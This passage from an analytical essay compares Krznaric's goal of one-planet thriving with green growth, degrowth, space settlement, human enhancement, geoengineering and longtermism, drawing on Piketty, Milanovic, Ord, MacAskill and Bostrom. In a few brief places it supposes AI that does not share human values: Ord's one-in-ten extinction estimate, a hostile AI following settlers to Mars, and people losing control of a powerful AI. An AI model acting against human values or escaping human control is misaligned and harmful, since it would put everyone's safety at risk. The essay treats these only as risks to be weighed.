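In these projections, clean energy reduces warming more than sufficiency does. Compared with the worst case, fast decarbonisation alone avoids more than 2°C of warming, and sufficiency alone avoids about 1.5°C. Once energy is clean, sufficiency avoids only a further 0.8°C, but that lowers warming from 2.6°C to 1.8°C. On these numbers, green growth misses the 2°C target even with an energy transition much faster than the present one.

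Someone with Pinker's confidence in technology could question the 2.6°C figure. Piketty and his colleagues assume almost no carbon capture, which they consider too speculative, and the remaining emissions in their high-growth scenarios come from industry and livestock. Cheap carbon removal or a good substitute for beef would lower the figure. But the 1.8°C figure already depends on an extraordinary energy transition, and if governments only keep their current pledges, warming reaches 2.7°C even with sufficiency.

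The report is much weaker on materials. It calls for the share of spending on material sectors, such as food, construction and transport, to fall from 53 to 35 per cent. But it also finds that this share, adjusted for price changes, has stayed at 53 per cent since 1970. Factories make goods cheaper over time, so people spend a smaller share of their money on them while buying as many or more.

Norway and Sweden have been cited as examples because 30 to 35 per cent of working hours there already go to health and education. Parrique replies that this did not reduce either country's material use. Between 1992 and 2021, Norway's GDP rose by 86 per cent and its material footprint, which includes the materials behind its imports, rose by 93 per cent. Sweden managed relative decoupling, with GDP up 95 per cent and materials up 56 per cent. Its GDP per tonne grew by about 0.8 per cent a year, but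 it needed to grow by 2.3 per cent a year just to keep the footprint level. Tonnes are a crude measure, since a tonne of gravel does far less harm than a tonne of coal, but these figures give no evidence that economies use less material as they become richer.

Parrique also objects that the report models only one planetary boundary, climate change, while the world economy grows to four times its present size. This is a serious gap, since the plan's stated aim, in its subtitle, is prosperity "within planetary boundaries". Even on climate, a world 1.8°C warmer would have far more carbon dioxide in its air than the planetary boundary allows. By Krznaric's standard, the plan would reach the social floor but still exceed the ecological ceiling. The plan is also hard to place on his three curves, because it would transform taxation, work and diet while quadrupling world GDP.

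Parrique would rather go further. The same team modelled a world that converges on €15,000 per person, 11 per cent below today's global average. With sufficiency and fast decarbonisation, this world warms by 1.5°C. France's income would fall by 61 per cent, while Sudan's would still grow by about 4 per cent a year. Cutting the income target by three-quarters avoids 0.3°C of warming, while the €30,000 and €45,000 targets avoid only 0.1°C. Avoiding 0.3°C would spare many people from floods and heat, but that is a small benefit for a very large sacrifice.

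He argues that it is hardly a sacrifice if we count free time. Piketty and his colleagues value an hour of leisure at the hourly wage, then add the benefits of a cooler climate. By this method their plan is worth €227,000 per person, and Parrique calculates about €248,000 for the €15,000 world, where people would work about five hours a week. The method can't support this conclusion because it values the last hour of leisure as highly as the first. As a result, before climate benefits are added, a society that did no work and had no income would score exactly as well as either plan.

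### Would anyone vote for it?

The economist Branko Milanovic thinks post-growth ideas fail politically before the question of physical limits matters. In an essay first posted in 2017 and reprinted as *The Illusion of “Degrowth” in a Poor and Unequal World* (Milanovic, 2025), he imagines that governments freeze world GDP at its current level. The median after-tax income in the West was then about $14,600 a year, and 91 per cent of humanity earned less. Raising all of them to that level would take 2.7 times the world's GDP. To stay within the frozen total, everyone would have to live on the global average of $5,500, and about 87 per cent of Westerners had more than that. People above the average would lose almost two-thirds of their income, and the richest tenth of humanity would lose 80 per cent. Milanovic doubts that even supporters of degrowth would vote for this.

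His arithmetic shows how poor the world is, which matters to any proposal for sharing what we already have. But he assumes that technology won't improve and that every part of the economy shrinks together, so that schools and trains, like factories, operate for a third of their normal time. In his Resilience article, Hickel replies that degrowth means using less energy and material, and that governments should choose what to cut. They would scale down SUVs, advertising and private jets, for example, and expand public services and renewable energy. People who don't have to pay for healthcare or high rents can live well on a lower income.

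Parrique adds that researchers now model specific policies and let GDP fall as far as it will. Zwetsloot and colleagues (2026) modelled seven policies for Sweden, including much shorter working hours, a universal basic income and higher corporate taxes. In their model, Swedish GDP falls by about 35 per cent by 2050, but poverty, inequality and unemployment also fall. Mihci and Attar (2026) modelled six countries over ten years and found a 56 per cent cut in emissions with a 27 per cent fall in GDP. Emissions per unit of GDP fell by about 40 per cent, so changes in what these economies produced and how they produced it cut emissions more than the fall in GDP did.

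These replies address the charge of immiseration but not the question about votes, because a model in which Swedes live well on less doesn't establish that they would choose to. Milanovic's own remedy, taxes on the goods that cause the most emissions, also needs voters' support. In 2018, the year it repealed its wealth tax, France planned a large rise in its carbon tax. Drivers would have paid more to get to work while aviation fuel stayed exempt, and the "yellow vest" protests forced the government to drop the increase.

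Piketty and his colleagues concluded that ecological policy must visibly take from the rich. Their plan would tax about 1 per cent of the world's population, with billionaires paying 20 per cent of their wealth every year. They calculate that 89 per cent of people would at least double their income by 2100 and that fewer than 2 per cent would see it fall. In North America 14 per cent would lose income, mostly people at the very top. The economist Noah Smith nevertheless accused Piketty of wanting the "deliberate impoverishment" of much of the world, in a comment that Parrique quotes. Smith is plainly wrong about incomes, but he has a better case on freedom of choice, since the plan has North Americans eating less than a quarter as much red meat and Piketty's team is open to a fixed allowance of flights.

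The plan also has critics on the left. In Jacobin's *Thomas Piketty’s Utopian Socialism* (2026), Virgilio Urbina Lazardi complains that the plan asks workers in rich countries to atone for empire when they should be fighting capital. In *A Global Socialism Built on Shared Prosperity* (2026), Piketty and the report's other coordinators answer that faster growth in the North would have to come at the expense of the South, the climate or both. That is correct given their carbon budget. But for two centuries, most Northern workers could get richer without anyone else in their country getting poorer. In an economy that barely grows, their incomes can rise much only if somebody else's falls, and those with the most to lose have the money to campaign against such a change.

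## Space settlement, human enhancement and technological repair as rival goals

Krznaric discussed three technology-centred futures with Mason. In the first, which he calls techno-escape, people settle other worlds. Elon Musk, for example, has said that his main reason for accumulating wealth is to help pay for a city on Mars. In techno-split, some people use technology to become a new kind of human. In techno-fix, societies carry on much as they do now and repair the damage with technology. Krznaric said he had tried hard to see technology as a neutral tool but had become sceptical of some kinds, and would rather have an economic revolution than a technological one.

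### Techno-escape

In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), Musk argued that some disaster will eventually wipe out humanity if everyone stays on Earth. He proposed a self-sustaining Martian city of about a million people, which he thought would take 40 to 100 years to establish after the first voyage. Sagan had made a similar case in *Pale Blue Dot*, arguing that asteroids and comets hit every planet sooner or later.

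Settling a second world could protect humanity from dangers that strike only one planet, such as an asteroid. If two inhabited worlds each faced an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing both would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But some dangers are not independent, because a war could reach both worlds. The second world would also have to make its own antibiotics and computer chips, or its inhabitants would die soon after the first world was lost.

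In the Long Now Foundation essay, Krznaric objects that terraforming Mars, which means changing its air and temperature until people could live outdoors, might take centuries, if it is possible at all. The planetary scientists Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards (2018) strengthened this objection by calculating that all the carbon dioxide people could readily release on Mars would raise its air pressure to only about 2 per cent of Earth's. However, Musk's city could be indoors, so the objection doesn't rule out his plan.

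Krznaric also says that the more people focus on other worlds, the less likely they are to take care of this one. He quotes the cosmologist Martin Rees, who calls it "a dangerous delusion" to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems. In *On the Future* (2018), Rees writes that mass emigration makes no sense because nowhere else in the solar system is as mild as Antarctica or the top of Everest. But he doesn't want to delay all settlement of Mars. He wishes good luck to the privately funded adventurers who he thinks may live there by 2100, and expects them to redesign their bodies to cope.

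Krznaric gives no evidence in the essay that interest in space makes people neglect the Earth, and the history of space science mostly suggests otherwise. James Hansen, who warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988, had studied the clouds of Venus before the Earth's climate. Sagan and his colleagues developed the idea of nuclear winter partly by observing how dust storms cool the surface of Mars. The Apollo 8 astronauts' photograph *Earthrise* (1968) became a symbol of the environmental movement, though nobody knows how many people it moved to act.

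These cases involve exploration, and a belief that humanity will soon have a second home might affect people differently. Krznaric could point to the White House's 2025 proposal to cut NASA's Earth science funding by about half while adding $1 billion for programmes focused on Mars. But Congress kept most of the Earth science money, and the administration disliked climate research for other reasons, so this is weak evidence of a general tendency.

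### Techno-split

Krznaric told Mason about several groups who hope to go beyond present human limits. Some want medicine to add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people can live indefinitely. Others want implants that give them perfect memories, or hope to copy their minds into computers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for human enhancement in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He reasoned that people already value health, understanding and the capacity for joy, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the most an unaided human body can manage were also the best amount to have. Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) had earlier proposed a "reversal test" for people who think that raising human intelligence would be harmful. Under this test, anyone who also objects to lowering it should explain why the present level happens to be the best one.

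Krznaric worries, with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that rich people will get enhancements first and treat everyone else as inferior, though he doesn't deny that a longer life or a better memory could be good for the person who has it. Harari suggests looking at how colonial rulers treated their subjects, or how humans treat animals today. Krznaric is only half persuaded. He thinks some enhancement is almost inevitable, and mentions people with internet-connected pacemakers and Neil Harbisson, who has an antenna coming out of his head. He also expects the cyborgs of the next couple of centuries to fall in love and get anxious much as we do, but thinks the dangerous split would come when enhanced and unenhanced people could no longer recognise each other's feelings.

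Bostrom's remedy for unequal access is to subsidise enhancements for the poor. The history of HIV treatment suggests that this can work, but slowly. In 2000 the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. Generic versions now cost less than $100, but millions of Africans died while the price was falling.

One-planet thriving doesn't obviously forbid a techno-split. Everyone could have enough food, a decent home and a vote within the Earth's limits while a small minority lived to 200. Krznaric's objection therefore relies on his separate commitment to justice.

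Longer lives for everyone would conflict more directly with the goal. About 130 million people are born each year and 60 million die, roughly two-thirds of them from causes linked to ageing. If medicine ended those deaths, the population would grow by about 110 million a year instead of 70 million, unless people had fewer children. Krznaric has another reason to be wary. He sees some beauty in death, and told Mason that recognising that our lives are finite connects us with our ancestors and descendants. But someone who lives to 200 can still care about people born in 500 years' time, and might pay more attention to the climate of the next century because they expect to be alive then.

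### Techno-fix

Krznaric's example of a techno-fix is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The best-known proposal is for aircraft to spray sulphur into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Smith and Wagner (2018) estimated that this would cost about $2.25 billion a year for the first 15 years, a small fraction of the cost of replacing the world's energy system.

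In *A Case for Climate Engineering* (2013), the physicist David Keith proposed starting geoengineering on a small scale, increasing it gradually and stopping if serious harm appeared. He also wanted governments to cut emissions. The most careful advocates of geoengineering therefore don't hold the view that Krznaric attributes to techno-fix, that humanity can carry on as it is.

Krznaric replies that nobody can try such an experiment on a spare planet first, and that a mistake might stop the Asian monsoon and kill billions of people. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 provided a partial test. Its sulphur cooled the Earth by about half a degree the following year, but rainfall over land also dropped, and one brief eruption can't show what decades of spraying would do. Keith's gradual start doesn't fully solve the problem either. The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues (2010) argued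 that natural variations in the weather would hide the effects of a small trial, so a proper test would amount to full deployment.

His monsoon example may exaggerate the danger, but Haywood and colleagues (2013) found that large eruptions in the northern hemisphere preceded three of the four driest summers in the Sahel between 1900 and 2010. Spraying both hemispheres evenly should reduce this risk. Krznaric could put more emphasis on how geoengineering would bind later generations. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so people would have to keep replacing them for as long as the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. If a war interrupted the flights, much of the warming they had masked would return within a decade or so.

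Krznaric invokes the precautionary principle and says that people today have no right to impose such risks on future generations. But every course now open to us, including continuing to burn fossil fuels, means experimenting on the only planet we have without a trial run. This is also true of a post-growth world economy, although a single city or country could at least try it first.

Solar geoengineering would not satisfy Daly's waste rule, because carbon dioxide would keep accumulating and acidifying the oceans. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and bury it could help humanity obey the rule. Although they are a techno-fix in the ordinary sense, one-planet thriving gives no reason to reject them if they work and don't use too much energy or land.

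### The base-camp argument

In the Long Now Foundation essay, Krznaric argues that settling space should wait until humanity has learned to live within the Earth's biocapacity. After that, he says, people can terraform Mars as much as they like. He compares this to a mountaineer making sure that base camp has ample supplies before trying a risky summit. He told Mason that once humanity uses only one Earth's worth of resources a year, he will be the first to try sending his brain into space.

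This leaves it unclear whether one-planet thriving is humanity's final goal or a first condition for reaching another. It could be the final goal, with Mars as an optional excursion, just as many tourists walk to Everest base camp and go home happy. But a mountaineer stocks a camp in order to climb, and if humanity is like the mountaineer, Krznaric hasn't told us what the ultimate goal is.

Living within the Earth's means is probably best read as a permanent condition for whatever else people do. Climbers need their base camp until they are all safely down, and a society that settled Mars would still need to keep the Earth habitable. This reading explains why Krznaric can call the goal both "primary" and compatible with terraforming. It also makes the goal a limit on other pursuits, and so less like a telos, or ultimate aim.

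How long humanity would have to wait depends heavily on the measure. Humanity currently uses 1.73 Earths. If that figure fell by 2 per cent a year, it would reach one Earth in about 27 years, and at 1 per cent a year it would take about 55. Getting carbon dioxide back below its planetary boundary could take centuries without large-scale removal. Requiring that the social floor be met too, which Krznaric doesn't mention in his permission, would make the wait longer.

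The mountaineering comparison works best where the same people and supplies serve both the camp and the climb. Most rocket engineers would not otherwise be insulating houses, although the money that pays them could go to insulation. Some of the work, such as recycling water, also serves both purposes. The crew of the International Space Station recover 98 per cent of their water, and a Martian city would have to waste even less.

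Krznaric might reply that people haven't yet managed even a small base camp. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare complex of greenhouses in Arizona, to see whether they could live on what it grew and recycled. Oxygen fell from 21 to about 14 per cent of the air, partly because microbes in the rich soil used it up, and after 16 months the managers had to pump more in. A Martian colony with the same problem couldn't get more quickly. This is a good argument for practising on Earth first, but that practice could start long before humanity's footprint falls to one Earth.

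### If disaster comes first

If a catastrophe is coming, humanity shouldn't wait to settle space until it has put Earth in order. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He presents these figures as rough personal judgements.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
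|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

If these figures are even roughly right, they give little reason to hurry to Mars. Asteroids, the classic argument for leaving, are the smallest danger in the table, and in 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Even after a large impact, the Earth would have air and water, so a well-stocked bunker would be safer than a Martian city and much cheaper. Mars might help more against a pandemic, because a journey of six months or more is a good quarantine, but a hostile AI could presumably follow people there.

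Ord's estimates also challenge Krznaric's claim that one-planet thriving is "our best guarantee of a long-term future". Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is more than 30 times as likely as climate change to end humanity's prospects, and living within the planet's biocapacity would not by itself prevent one. Krznaric told Mason that the world needs long-term thinking right now to plan for genetically engineered pandemics, but one-planet thriving offers no guidance on them. The best defence of the goal is that it could reduce such risks indirectly, since Ord also thinks that environmental damage makes other disasters more likely, for example by adding to tensions between the great powers.

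### The comparison with longtermism

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill are leading advocates of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Krznaric begins from a similar thought, asking how anyone could ignore the well-being of an estimated 6.75 trillion future people. That figure comes from the writer Richard Fisher and assumes that about 135 million births a year will continue for 50,000 years.

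Some of Krznaric's admirers want to keep his ideas separate from the longtermist movement. When the podcast EU Scream (2024) interviewed him, its producers asked how a focus on future generations could stay distinct from longtermism and effective altruism, which they associated with the jailed cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2020, Krznaric used the word "long-termism" for long-term thinking of any kind, including Gus Levy's long-term greed. The harshest criticism of the movement comes from other writers.

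Krznaric assumes that the 6.75 trillion future people will be born and asks what we owe them. Many longtermists also think it would be good for there to be more of them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that if people's lives go well enough, a civilisation that is twice as large or lasts twice as long is twice as good. He sees this as a moral case for settling space. Krznaric's golden rule for future generations creates no duty to bring more people into existence, so leaving Mars unsettled wrongs no one who might have been born there.

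This difference affects how bad people consider extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because only the second removes all future generations. Someone who agrees with Parfit will spend heavily to prevent even unlikely causes of extinction. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary observes that longtermists consider misaligned AI and engineered pathogens the most probable causes. Krznaric gives much more attention to climate change and the loss of species, which can ruin billions of lives without killing everybody.

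MacAskill replies that the practical conflict is small. In *Future People Count* (Publishers Weekly, 2022), he says there is "remarkable overlap" between what is best for people now and for future generations. Among his examples are preparing for pandemics and fighting extreme climate change. Krznaric would support both, but he and MacAskill would still disagree about how to divide a limited budget between these causes.

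Longtermists should be able to accept the base-camp argument, provided that putting the Earth in order first makes humanity even slightly safer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies prevents an enormous number of possible lives. But because the galaxies will last for billions of years, he concluded that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same ratio, a century's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by just one in 10 million.

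In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as a kind of existential catastrophe. A longtermist can endorse one-planet thriving as a condition to be met first, but Bostrom would regard it as a catastrophe if it were a final goal that kept humanity on one planet with modest technology. Krznaric would allow people to terraform Mars, which suggests that he doesn't want this outcome, but he regards it as far less bad than Bostrom does.

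They also disagree about growth. MacAskill fears that if technological progress stopped now, humanity would long remain able to make terrible weapons but unable to protect itself from them. He compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without a rope, who must keep going to reach safety because they will tire and fall if they stop. Krznaric's mountaineer, by contrast, has a camp to stay in. Which picture is right depends on whether new technology now removes dangers faster than it creates them. The two largest risks in Ord's table both come from new technology.

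*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* attacks MacAskill's claims about growth, overpopulation and the value of nature, and calls longtermism a "deeply impoverished vision" of humanity's future. The charge of endless growth is partly unfair. MacAskill points out that if the economy kept growing at today's rate for 10,000 years, every atom within reach would have to produce trillions of times the world's present output. He thinks growth must end eventually, but that ending it too early would be dangerous.

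Other critics look at who supports the movement. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* reports that Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy", and argues that longtermism gets attention because of the billionaire politics it would impose on everyone else. That is a reason to watch what billionaires do with the idea, but it doesn't affect whether future people matter. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a reply from a supporter, accepts that the project could go wrong and calls for more discussion with its critics.

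MacAskill has also argued that people who plan for the distant future should choose aims flexible enough to survive changes in the world. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen about a 400-year-old charity for Scottish people in London, which made sense when they were poor immigrants and makes less sense now. One-planet thriving is quite flexible in this sense, because people will need food and a stable climate in any century, but a fixed rule that nobody may work on Mars until the footprint reaches one Earth would be less so.

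### Krznaric on AI

In the Long Now Foundation essay, Krznaric names autonomous weapons under AI control among the risks that call for long-term thinking. Four years later, in *History for Tomorrow* (2024), he discusses AI at greater length and looks to the origins of capitalism for ideas about how to control it. According to the blog review Resident Judge's *‘History for Tomorrow’ by Roman Krznaric* (2025), he compares AI with the financial capitalism of the Dutch East India Company and the Scottish financier John Law. Both are human creations without feelings that grow into vast, complex systems, where trouble in one part spreads to the rest. The AI risks he has in mind are fake information, mass unemployment and military use. He suggests spreading ownership, as cooperatives and mutual aid societies did, but admits this would be hard in the AI industry.

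Krznaric told Mason that his test for new technologies such as cryptocurrencies is whether their development is consistent with thriving on one planet for the long term. For AI, part of that test would be energy use. Data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, which expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030. That counts against AI under the ecological ceiling, unless AI helps people save more energy elsewhere. Under the social floor, it matters who keeps the profits if machines take over people's work, and cooperative ownership is a relevant answer. Cooperative ownership is much less relevant to the danger that Ord considers the greatest, since the members of a cooperative could lose control of a powerful AI just as easily as the shareholders of a corporation.
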